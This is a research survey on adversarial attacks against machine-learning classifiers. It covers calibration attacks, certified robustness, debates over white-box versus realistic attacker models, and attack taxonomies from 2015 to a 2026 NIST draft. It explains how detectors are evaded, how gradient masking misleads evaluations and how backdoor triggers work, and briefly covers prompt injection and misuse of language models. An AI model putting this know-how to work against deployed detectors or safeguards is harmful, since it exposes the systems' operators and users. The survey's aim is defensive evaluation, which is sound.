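| Slightly altered outputs that mislead query attacks | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Top-ranked RobustBench model tested | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary images but did not help under attack. The RobustBench model held up fairly well, but it was poorly calibrated even without an attack.

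Compression scaling, which the researchers designed, had the lowest error under attack in five of six tests. It assumes that the model is usually right and maps all confidences into a narrow range near the top. With 15 bins and the top three as the range, no confidence can be below 0.80, so a hospital that sends scans below 0.80 to a doctor would never send one. It would have to send a fixed share of scans instead, starting with the least certain. Compression scaling improves calibration but largely preserves the order of the confidences, so wrong answers that an attacker has moved above right ones mostly stay there.

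The evidence on ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, is mixed. With a perturbation limit of 0.0005 and access to the weights, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack raised the average error of a single ResNet-50 to 26.9% and that of ten combined to 13.4%. At 0.005, the figures were 55.5% and 51.1%, so the ensemble's advantage nearly disappeared. Ledda and colleagues found ensembles of five the least robust of the methods they compared. They measured disagreement between the networks, and their attack directly reduced that disagreement in up to 150 steps. Galil and El-Yaniv used a single step and measured the confidence ranking. Ensembles that resist a weak attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

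### Guaranteed confidence

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given size can have a certain effect. Randomized smoothing provides one by classifying many copies of an input with random noise added. The usual version counts each copy's label as one vote and ignores how confident the network was. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the confidences, to prove that no perturbation within the given size can push the average confidence in the predicted class below a certain value.

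The simplest bound uses only the average confidence p over the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 size of at most R, the new average is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, no perturbation smaller than 0.40 can bring the average below 0.80, and none smaller than 0.82 can bring it below 0.50. An average above 0.50 also guarantees the label. In this example, the guarantee against a review at 0.80 thus covers perturbations about half as large as the guarantee against misclassification. *Certifying Confidence* tightens such bounds by using the whole distribution of confidences among the copies.

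*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to calibration. It covers the worst calibration error an attacker can cause when the predicted labels cannot change and each confidence has proven limits. Even narrow limits can allow a large error. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right with a confidence of 0.90 for each, and every confidence is guaranteed to stay between 0.80 and 0.95. If an attacker had to move all the confidences together, the ECE could rise from 0 to at most 0.10. An attacker who can move them separately can lower the right answers to 0.80 and raise the wrong ones to 0.95, which gives an ECE of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275.

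*Calibration Attacks* tested the certified lower bounds on images that an attacker had already altered. The bounds did not differ significantly from those for the original images, but the smoothed classifier lost accuracy. Smoothing also runs the network many times for each input, which makes it slow for a service that has to answer quickly.

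## Is the best-informed attacker the right one to plan for?

Researchers usually test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), this white-box setting became the most common because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. It also became practical because researchers publish their models and code. Companies that run spam filters or fraud detectors mostly don't publish theirs, and people who attack those systems usually know much less. Researchers disagree about how much such a company can learn from a test against a fully informed attacker.

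### The case for assuming full knowledge

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography to classifiers. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay secret, even when the attacker is supposed to have only black-box access.

One reason to plan for the best-informed attacker is that secret details of a classifier can leak. Google's filter for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords, was built into the Chrome browser, so every Chrome user had a copy. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers cracked the filter in 2016. One successful attacker can also inform many others. Duddu and colleagues compare the possible trade in information about models to existing criminal markets, where one person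 steals data and another buys it to commit identity theft.

The other reason is that an attacker who knows more can always imitate one who knows less, by ignoring the extra knowledge. If K′ includes everything in K, then

best possible success with K ≤ best possible success with K′

as long as both attackers may make the same changes to the input. A defence that withstands every white-box attack therefore also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

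Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, as cryptographers allow a secret key, provided that each secret is easy to replace if it leaks and attackers can't work it out from queries. Random noise that the system draws afresh for each input meets both conditions. A fixed secret vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to find the vector. By the same standard, a model's weights are a poor secret. Replacing them means training a new model, which may well share the old one's weaknesses, and attackers can often copy a model by querying it.

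Even when nobody is attacking, a developer may also want to know the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. If a determined attacker with full knowledge cannot make the system fail, chance events are unlikely to.

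### Knowing about the defence

The 2015 grid describes what the attacker knows about the network and its training data, but has no entry for knowledge of a defence. Developers often add a defence around a classifier, such as a second model that rejects suspicious inputs. An attacker can have all the classifier's weights without knowing that the second model exists.

In a 2017 study of such detectors, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers:

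- The unaware attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier as if it were undefended.
- The fully aware attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- The partly aware attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters.

Suppose a hospital's detector gives each scan a suspicion score and rejects high scores. The unaware attacker may fool the classifier and still get caught. The fully aware attacker can look for a perturbation that minimises

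−ln p(t) + λ · suspicion score

where t is the target class and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The partly aware attacker can train a similar detector, run the same search on it, and hope that the result transfers.

Leaving this knowledge unstated made some defences look stronger than they were. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) criticise papers that claimed white-box security but had tested only against an attacker unaware of the defence. They point out that many earlier defences already withstood that attacker, and that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use. Carlini and Wagner had included the unaware attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it. In the 2019 paper, they regret not having made this explicit and ask others to stop citing their study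 to justify testing only against that attacker.

Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the specific defence being tested. Running well-known attacks with their standard settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. A developer who reports that ten standard attacks failed has shown little if nobody also tried to design an attack for that defence.

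### When the better-informed attacker seems to do worse

In some published tests, attackers who had the model's weights did worse than attackers who didn't. For example, the digit classifier in an earlier section resisted a gradient step computed from its own weights much better than one computed from a surrogate. These results are consistent with the inequality above, which concerns the best possible attack, because a test measures only the attacks that somebody ran.

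The usual cause is a masked gradient, which means the defence makes the gradient useless for finding inputs that fool the model but doesn't remove those inputs. Suppose the developer of the small linear classifier with scores A = 2x, B = 2y and C = −2x adds a step that rounds x and y to the nearest tenth before computing the scores. A tiny change to (1, 0.5) now has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack starting there makes no progress. But (0.74, 0.76) rounds to (0.7, 0.8), which the model classifies as B, so the input that fools the model is about as close to (1, 0.5) as it was before the defence.

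An attacker who can only query this model may find it easily. The probability of B rises from 0.27 at (1, 0.5) to 0.31 at (1, 0.6), which is enough to choose a direction. An attacker with the weights can make the same comparison, or can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient and restore it when testing the result. With either method, the better-informed attacker again does at least as well as the one limited to queries.

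In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. They recommend that any threat model assume, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. It applies the term to the attacker's goals as well as knowledge. If a model seems to keep more accuracy against an attacker who accepts any wrong class than against one who needs a particular wrong class, the first attack must have missed errors that the second found, because an input that produces the particular class also meets the first attacker's goal.

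Carlini and colleagues turn this into a set of checks. Attacks without gradients should rarely succeed on an image where gradient attacks fail. Attacks that take many steps should do better than those that take one, and allowing a very large perturbation should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. A defence that fails one of these checks probably has masked gradients, though passing them all doesn't prove that it works.

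Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. There are exceptions. Dong and colleagues tested a network with internal random noise, and it resisted query attacks much better than an attack that used its weights. For a company that can keep its weights secret, the white-box result would be too pessimistic.

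### Do real attackers need small perturbations?

Gilmer and colleagues object to a different part of the usual test, the limit on the size of the perturbation. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. The table lists some of the things attackers have to preserve instead.

| What the attacker's input has to be | Example |
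|---|---|
| Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| Something that looks normal to people | A banned visitor wears a disguise past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | A spammer gets an advertisement through, or a virus still runs |
| A given input with its content intact | Somebody streams a boxing match illegally past a copyright filter |
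| Indistinguishable from a given input | None found |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has an odd border. People already evade copyright filters with visible changes, such as cropping a video or filming a television screen. An attacker would often prefer a less noticeable change, since it may work for longer, but will use an obvious one if it is easier.

The altered stop sign is a weak example by this standard. Somebody who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of driverless cars have to deal with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues are equally doubtful about an example suggested by Papernot and colleagues, in which a forged cheque makes a bank's classifier read a larger amount. A bank clerk who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction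 will reverse the payment.

A guarantee against small perturbations may cover very little. The best defended digit classifier of the time was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attack that drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the classifier's weights, needed a median of six queries to find an error. Another attack changed the background pixels freely and left the digit alone. The classifier got every one of these images wrong, although a person could still read the digits.

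An attacker may succeed without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Even the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit misclassifies about one unaltered image in 16. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this last point, and the paper includes his dissent. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. A single gradient step finds an error in most undefended models, and the same error often works on other models, so such an error may be more dangerous than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

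Carlini and colleagues, who again include Goodfellow, accept that limits on the L2 or L∞ size of a change don't match real threats well. They defend these limits because they are precise enough to measure, and because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom. Failing the standard test is therefore bad news for any developer, but a pass is little evidence that the model can withstand an attacker who draws lines across the picture.

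Gilmer's objection is about what the attacker may do, so a developer who agrees with it can still assume that the attacker has full knowledge and plan for a more realistic set of changes.

### What attackers have done in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues question the assumption that attackers are well informed. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples or by anyone computing gradients, according to their 2023 presentation. They then looked at three cases from industry.

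The first was a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, its output was uncertain for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. For instance, phishers had written the Facebook logo in capital letters and a different font, which requires no access to the detector or knowledge of how it works.

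Draganovic and colleagues describe how a detector of this kind compares a page with the genuine sites of known brands and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. The system blocks the page if the confidence is high and treats it as harmless if it is low. If the confidence is in between, the system queues the page for human review and lets users see it in the meantime, to avoid blocking honest sites. A phisher whose page falls in this middle range has in effect achieved confidence reduction, the most modest goal in the 2015 grid, and that is enough to reach victims.

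Those victims also have to believe the page. Draganovic and colleagues showed real pages from the middle band to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people recognised the cruder ones as phishing. A perturbation that fools the detector is therefore no use to a phisher if it makes the page look wrong.

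The second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to send many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Facebook combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a rejection. The query attacks in earlier sections all rely on a clear answer to each query.

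The third was a contest in 2021 in which teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their expertise in phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more working time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none included human effort.

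This evidence doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded any page made with gradients that the detector confidently accepted. The incident database has a similar gap, because victims cannot report an attack they never noticed. At the end of their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

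Other searches have also found few convincing cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, which shows that the attack is possible but not that anyone else would attempt it. Criminals do attack systems that use machine learning, though. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) interviewed practitioners and found evidence of semi-automated fraud.

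Research from 2025 and 2026 has not changed this picture much. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested query attacks on commercial cloud services. The attacks worked less well than in earlier papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier evaluations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, a system that watches network traffic for break-ins. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

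### Inputs that still have to work

Malware and network traffic are harder to alter than photographs because the altered version must still work. A random change to a program may stop it from running, while any set of pixel values makes a picture.

Many of the values that a detector examines in network traffic also depend on one another. Suppose a detector uses the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. An attacker's connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 500 bytes. A gradient attack might lower the average to 250 without changing the other two values, a combination that no real connection can have. The attacker could split the data into 20 packets, but that changes the packet count, and possibly the timing, in ways that may look suspicious.

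In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) also note that changing a port number or a control flag may break the connection, and that delays may give the attacker away. They call white-box attacks on deployed intrusion detectors unrealistic, and say that examples made on a surrogate model often fail because network traffic varies so much between settings. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes attacks as especially impractical when the detector keeps changing, since an attack prepared on an earlier version may not work on the current one.

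Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can learn anything from such a detector. *A No-Defense Defense* points out that these systems are not designed for outsiders to query, and expects attackers to make simple changes without queries or any knowledge of the model. Such an attacker falls below the lowest level of the 2015 grid. Ennaji and colleagues think attackers can still pick up indirect clues, such as response times and packet delays. An attacker who sends many probes to collect them risks setting off an alarm.

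The need to keep an input working doesn't always favour the defender. As Gilmer and colleagues note, malware authors have no reason to stay close to an existing file. They can rewrite or encrypt most of a program as long as it still does the damage. A test that allows only small changes to a malware file may therefore make the detector look more robust than it is, even if the attacker has all the weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as running a similar search, but trying random changes and keeping the best. In that model, gradients save the attacker work but don't change which files evade the detector.

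### Which attacker to plan for

Much of the disagreement is about whether making an attack take more resources counts as security. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, a defence that raises the time needed to generate an adversarial example from one second to ten has not increased robustness. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attacker needs. The extra nine seconds would go unnoticed by an attacker who needs a single wrong answer, but a spammer who needs a million different messages would notice, because the computing time would rise from about 12 days to 116.

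The extra effort required of a less-informed attacker may also be temporary. The Square Attack needed only about a quarter as many queries to make Inception-v3 output a chosen class as the attack by Ilyas and colleagues had needed a year earlier. A company that relies on attacks requiring many queries has to keep checking how many the newest ones need.

Researchers and companies also need different things from a test. A researcher who publishes a defence makes a claim about attackers who can read the paper, so Carlini and colleagues are right to dismiss a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. A company has to decide where to spend its money, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common. Gilmer and colleagues add that if attackers don't adapt their method to the defender's model, the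 defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. This works until the attackers change their method, as spammers have often done.

Testing a classifier against an attacker who knows everything about it gives an upper bound on the risk, while testing it against realistic attackers gives an estimate. Suppose a company's detector faces 10,000 attacks a month. In 9,990 of them, the attacker knows nothing about the model and succeeds 5% of the time. In the other 10, the attacker has the model's weights and always succeeds. About 510 attacks get through. Halving the success rate of the uninformed attackers would stop 250 of these, while blocking every informed attacker would stop only 10. But if the weights leaked and every attacker could use them, all 10,000 attacks would get through. The company needs the estimate of 510 to set its budget and the upper bound of 10,000 to know how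 much damage a leak could do.

The second figure is a true limit only if the test found the best attack or the developer has a proof, and only for the changes to the input that the test allowed. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may be nothing like the attackers a particular system faces.

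How often attacks occur matters as well, because defences usually cost some ordinary accuracy. If a defence loses c percentage points on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked inputs is above

c / (c + g)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Bunzel's averages for defended CIFAR-10 models are a loss of 7.6 points of accuracy without an attack and a gain of about 53 points under attack. With those averages, a defended model would be worth using only if attackers were present more than about 12% of the time.

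That calculation assumes attackers who have the model's weights. If real attackers know so little that the defence gains only 10 points against them, the share rises to 43%. If each successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the share falls to 1.4% for informed attackers and 7% for uninformed ones. On these figures, a photo-sorting service could reasonably leave its model undefended, but a bank might not.

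## How are attacks classified now, and what became of the four goals?

The 2015 grid covers attackers who want a trained classifier to give a wrong or less confident answer. Later schemes also cover attacks on training, attacks that extract information, and attacks on the rest of the system, but distinguish the four goals less clearly.

### A broader scheme from the same group

A year after the grid, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proposed a broader scheme in *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. A revised version, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, followed in 2018.

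The researchers consider the whole path that data take through a system, such as from a driverless car's camera to its brakes. An attacker can tamper with the road sign the camera sees, the model, or the model's output before the car acts on it.

The paper sorts the attacker's goals by the three properties that computer security traditionally protects (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and adds privacy as a fourth. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy extract information about the model or its training data, such as patients' records. Attacks on integrity and availability affect the model's outputs. All four goals of the 2015 grid belong to this second group, but the paper's table of published attacks has separate columns for only two of them.

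| Goal in the 2015 grid | Place in the 2016 scheme | Column in the table of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | Integrity, and also availability | None |
| Misclassification | Integrity | Misprediction |
| Targeted misclassification | Integrity | None of its own |
| Source/target misclassification | Integrity | Source-target misprediction |

Papernot and colleagues place confidence reduction under two properties. They count it as a failure of integrity when it keeps an intrusion detector below its alarm threshold, and as a failure of availability when it makes a model unreliable for its users.

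They consider targeted misclassification with noise a minor security problem, because a person would not put the noise into any of the classes. They say the same about meaningless sounds that a speech recogniser accepts as words. This is reasonable if a person will see or hear the input, but not in the case of the thief with the stolen phone, where nobody is watching.

Including availability also lets the scheme describe harm that the grid misses. In one example, an attacker uses images that force a driverless car to stop immediately, which blocks a motorway. If the attacker did this by making a speed limit sign look like a stop sign to the model, the grid would classify the attack as source/target misclassification, the same as making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, and would not record the blocked motorway.

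### How the same group revised the knowledge axis

In 2016, every attack in the source-target column of the table was white-box. Papernot and colleagues concluded that choosing the model's output class is harder for a black-box attacker. Query attacks have since filled some of the empty cells, but they still need far more queries to produce a chosen class than to produce any wrong one.

Their white-box class includes anyone with some information about the model or its original training data, even a summary of the data. But their table also lists black-box attackers who have access to training data. An attacker at the 2015 paper's training-data level could therefore belong to either class, depending on whether the reader follows the definition or the table.

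The 2018 version improves the scale in two ways. It ranks an attacker who knows only the architecture below one who also knows the weights, whereas the 2015 grid had no level for knowing the architecture alone. It also moves access to the training data to a separate scale for attacks on training. This fits the earlier finding that such access does not belong in a single ranking with the other levels. The weakest capability on the new scale is reading the data, followed by adding data, modifying data and changing the learning algorithm.

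The second change creates a new problem. An attacker who copies the data to train a surrogate does not alter the target's training and attacks at test time, so this attacker fits poorly on a scale of attacks on training.

In the 2018 version, system designers should also decide whether to trust each of four groups fully, partly or not at all: the owners of the data, the providers who build the system, the customers who use it, and outsiders who may be able to influence its inputs. For a face-recognition service, a dishonest employee of the provider might have the model's weights, while a customer might only be able to query the model and a passer-by might only be able to stand in front of the camera. Deciding whom to trust makes it easier to see which levels of knowledge are realistic for a particular system, although the researchers deliberately recommend no standard set of trust assumptions.

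### The NIST taxonomy of 2025

Vassilev and colleagues' report for NIST treats predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. For knowledge, it uses the white-, grey- and black-box classes described earlier.

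There are three objectives:

| Objective | What the attacker causes | Example at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Users cannot get timely and reliable service | Queries that make the model use more energy or time |
| Integrity violation | The model does its job badly and gives predictions that suit the attacker | An altered image that the model misclassifies |
| Privacy compromise | The system leaks information about its training data, weights or architecture | Queries that reveal whether a record was in the training data |

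The first example, called an energy-latency attack, does not fit any category in the 2015 grid. The model may give every user the right answer, but too late to be useful.

The six capabilities describe what the attacker can control:

- Training data control: adding or changing training examples.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: altering inputs to the deployed model.
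- Label limit: having no control over the labels of the training examples.
- Source code control: changing the code of the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses.
- Query access: submitting inputs and receiving labels or confidences.

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, but it is listed as a capability because some poisoning attacks work even if somebody else labels the malicious examples correctly. The capabilities concern what the attacker can do, though query access also gives the attacker information. This use of "capability" is closer to Biggio and colleagues' than to the 2015 grid's.

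The taxonomy lists capabilities separately, so it can cover attacks that span training and deployment. A backdoor attack, for example, plants a trigger during training and uses it at deployment. If the trigger is a sticker that makes the model label a stop sign "speed limit", the result is the same as in source/target misclassification. The 2015 grid excludes this attack because it involves training. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an integrity violation that requires control of both training and testing data.

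The four goals fall mostly under integrity violations. The report's index has two entries for attacks that only alter inputs at deployment, "evasion" (NISTAML.022) and "black-box evasion" (NISTAML.025), so it divides these attacks by what the attacker knows rather than by the four goals. One definition in the report describes evasion as altering the model's predictions "to the attacker's choices", which suggests that the attacker picks the class. Another requires only that the model misclassify the input. The index also contains "targeted poisoning", but there "targeted" means aimed at a few chosen inputs, as it did for Barreno and colleagues.

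A broad entry is probably good enough for the index, which is meant to help readers find attacks and the defences against them. Adversarial training, for example, can help against both an attacker who wants any wrong class and one who wants a particular class. Someone measuring the risk still needs the distinction, because the two attackers may have very different success rates.

Confidence reduction is harder to classify. Evasion changes the model's predictions, and it is unclear whether lowering the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75 counts if the label stays the same. The description of query access counts both labels and confidences as predictions, which suggests that it does. But the attacker who overloads a hospital's doctors with uncertain scans is interfering with the service, which sounds more like an availability breakdown. For predictive AI, the index lists only one availability attack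 that requires no tampering with the training data or the model, the energy-latency attack. That doesn't seem to fit either, because the hospital's model is no slower than before.

### Classifying an attack on a stop sign

Suppose an attacker has the weights of a traffic-sign classifier but not its training data, and puts stickers on a stop sign so that the model outputs "speed limit". The next table shows how three of the schemes classify this attack and four variations.

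| Attack | 2015 grid | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" becomes "speed limit" | Source/target misclassification, architecture level | Integrity, source-target misprediction, white-box | Integrity, evasion, grey-box |
| "Stop" becomes any other class | Misclassification, architecture level | Integrity, misprediction, white-box | Integrity, evasion, grey-box |
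| "Stop" becomes "speed limit", but the attacker can only query the model | Source/target misclassification, oracle level | Integrity, source-target misprediction, black-box | Integrity, black-box evasion, black-box |
| Confidence in "stop" falls from 0.90 to 0.75 | Confidence reduction, architecture level | Integrity, lower confidence, white-box | Objective unclear, grey-box |
| "Speed limit" becomes "stop", to block a road | Source/target misclassification, architecture level | Availability, white-box | Integrity, evasion, grey-box |

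The first, second and last attacks have the same description in the NIST taxonomy. The 2015 grid separates the first from the second but not from the last. The 2016 scheme separates all three, although the last counts as an attack on either integrity or availability, depending on why the attacker wants the car to stop.

None of the labels reflects much about the use of stickers. Testing data control covers both a person who edits an image file and a person who can only change the sign in front of the camera. Papernot and colleagues' table of attacks does separate attackers who can edit the model's input directly from those who can reach it "through pipeline only".

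Physical attacks are harder because the change has to survive the camera and any image processing. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples and photographed the printouts, and an object recognition model still misclassified them. The printouts also misled a different model in a smartphone app. Sharif and colleagues printed perturbations on glasses frames, which made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer, but they had less success making the model identify the wearer as a specific person. Papernot and colleagues, who describe both experiments, conclude that physical attacks often need larger perturbations. An attacker may therefore succeed less often with stickers than with image files.

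Many security teams also consult catalogues of known attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS and a similar list of AI-specific threats from OWASP, a software security organisation, for paying too little attention to a system's life cycle, to AI agents, and to the links between attacks and harmful content. Cisco sells security products and presents its own framework as an alternative, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

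A catalogue shows what attackers have already tried, while a grid can also reveal untried combinations, as the empty source-target cells did in 2016.

### The 2026 draft

NIST published an early draft of its taxonomy in 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it with a new draft in 2023. The first edition of the current series came out in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, NIST SP 2400-102 E2026 by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, with comments open until 18 December.

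The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use this terminology. The new name therefore does not mean the taxonomy covers only extremely capable systems.

According to its announcement, the NIST (2026) draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and on defences against those attacks. It adds an index of attacks on these systems alongside a general index. Its abstract lists the same dimensions as the 2025 edition: types of machine learning, life-cycle stages, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions a change in how to classify attacks on classifiers. The 2025 edition is the safer reference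 for those attacks until NIST publishes a final version of the draft.

### Outputs other than a single label

The four goals assume a model that chooses one class for the whole input. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Suppose a detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50, and an attacker lowers the confidence of the box around a stop sign from 0.90 to 0.40. The detector then no longer reports the sign. By the 2015 definitions, this is at most confidence reduction, because the detector has not put the sign in a wrong class. But a car that relies on the detector may fail to stop, just as it might if the sign were misclassified.

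The opposite error, a box around an object that does not exist, resembles a fooling image because neither has a source class. *RenderBender* reasonably counts missed and false detections separately from misclassification. An attacker may also move a box without changing its class, for example to make a pedestrian seem further away, and this fits none of the four goals.

Regression models output a number. Papernot and colleagues extend their scheme to one kind, autoregressive models, which predict the next value in a series from the previous ones:

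x(t) = c₁ · x(t−1) + c₂ · x(t−2) + … + c_k · x(t−k)

Such models are common in market forecasting. Alfeld and colleagues studied an attacker who alters the past values, within a budget, to get a desired forecast. Papernot and colleagues put this attack in the source-target column, which is presumably why they used the word "misprediction" there instead of "misclassification".

Suppose the model uses two past values with c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 0.3, and both values are 100. The forecast is 90. To raise it by Δ, the attacker needs a change with an L2 size of at least

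Δ / √(c₁² + c₂²)

For a forecast of 93, this is 3 / 0.67, or about 4.5. The attacker can raise the latest value by 4 and the one before it by 2, which adds 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.

Source/target misclassification carries over well to this model, because the attacker starts with a given series and wants a given forecast. Misclassification does not, because almost any change to the input changes the forecast a little, so somebody has to decide how large a change counts as an error. If the limit is 3, causing any error requires changing the input by 4.5, and forcing a forecast of 99 requires a change three times as large. If the limit is 1, the second attack requires a change nine times as large as the first. The extra change needed to force a chosen output therefore depends on an arbitrary limit, whereas in a classifier it depends on where the class boundaries lie.

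The other two goals lose most of their meaning. An attacker who may submit any series can solve the equation to get any forecast, but the forecast for an invented series is not wrong in any useful sense. Confidence reduction requires a confidence score, which this model does not output.

Papernot and colleagues also extend the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that earn rewards. An attacker can alter one frame of a video game to make the model choose a wrong action. If the model picks from a fixed list of actions, each choice is a classification, and all four goals apply to it. But the goals do not describe the outcome of the game. A series of slightly worse moves may lose the game even if a single wrong move may do no harm.

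### Generated text

The extension is weakest for generated text. A language model has no fixed list of possible answers, and many answers to the same question can be right. It may also word its answer differently each time, even when nobody is attacking it. Defining a successful attack as "any output other than the original one" would therefore include harmless rewordings.

Confidence is also hard to interpret. If a model writes 50 words and gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This low probability is little evidence that the answer is wrong, because most of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same answer.

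Researchers can restore the four goals by sorting the possible texts into classes. For example, they might sort answers to a question about a medicine into "correct", "wrong" and "no answer". Misclassification then means getting any answer outside "correct", and source/target misclassification means getting an answer in a chosen class. The results depend on who or what does the sorting, as in the attacks on multimodal models. With only two classes, such as "refused" and "complied", misclassification and source/target misclassification are the same, as they are for a spam filter.

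An attack can also succeed without producing an incorrect answer, since a model that complies with a forbidden request may give accurate information. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a fourth objective, misuse, for attackers who get around the restrictions on what a model may produce. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the report called this class "abuse" before 2025, and the authors renamed it to cover a wider range of attacks.

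An attacker's goal is also harder to infer from the method of attack for generative AI than for classifiers. The index for predictive AI lists evasion under only one objective, while the index for generative AI lists prompt injection, the use of input text to change a model's behaviour, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

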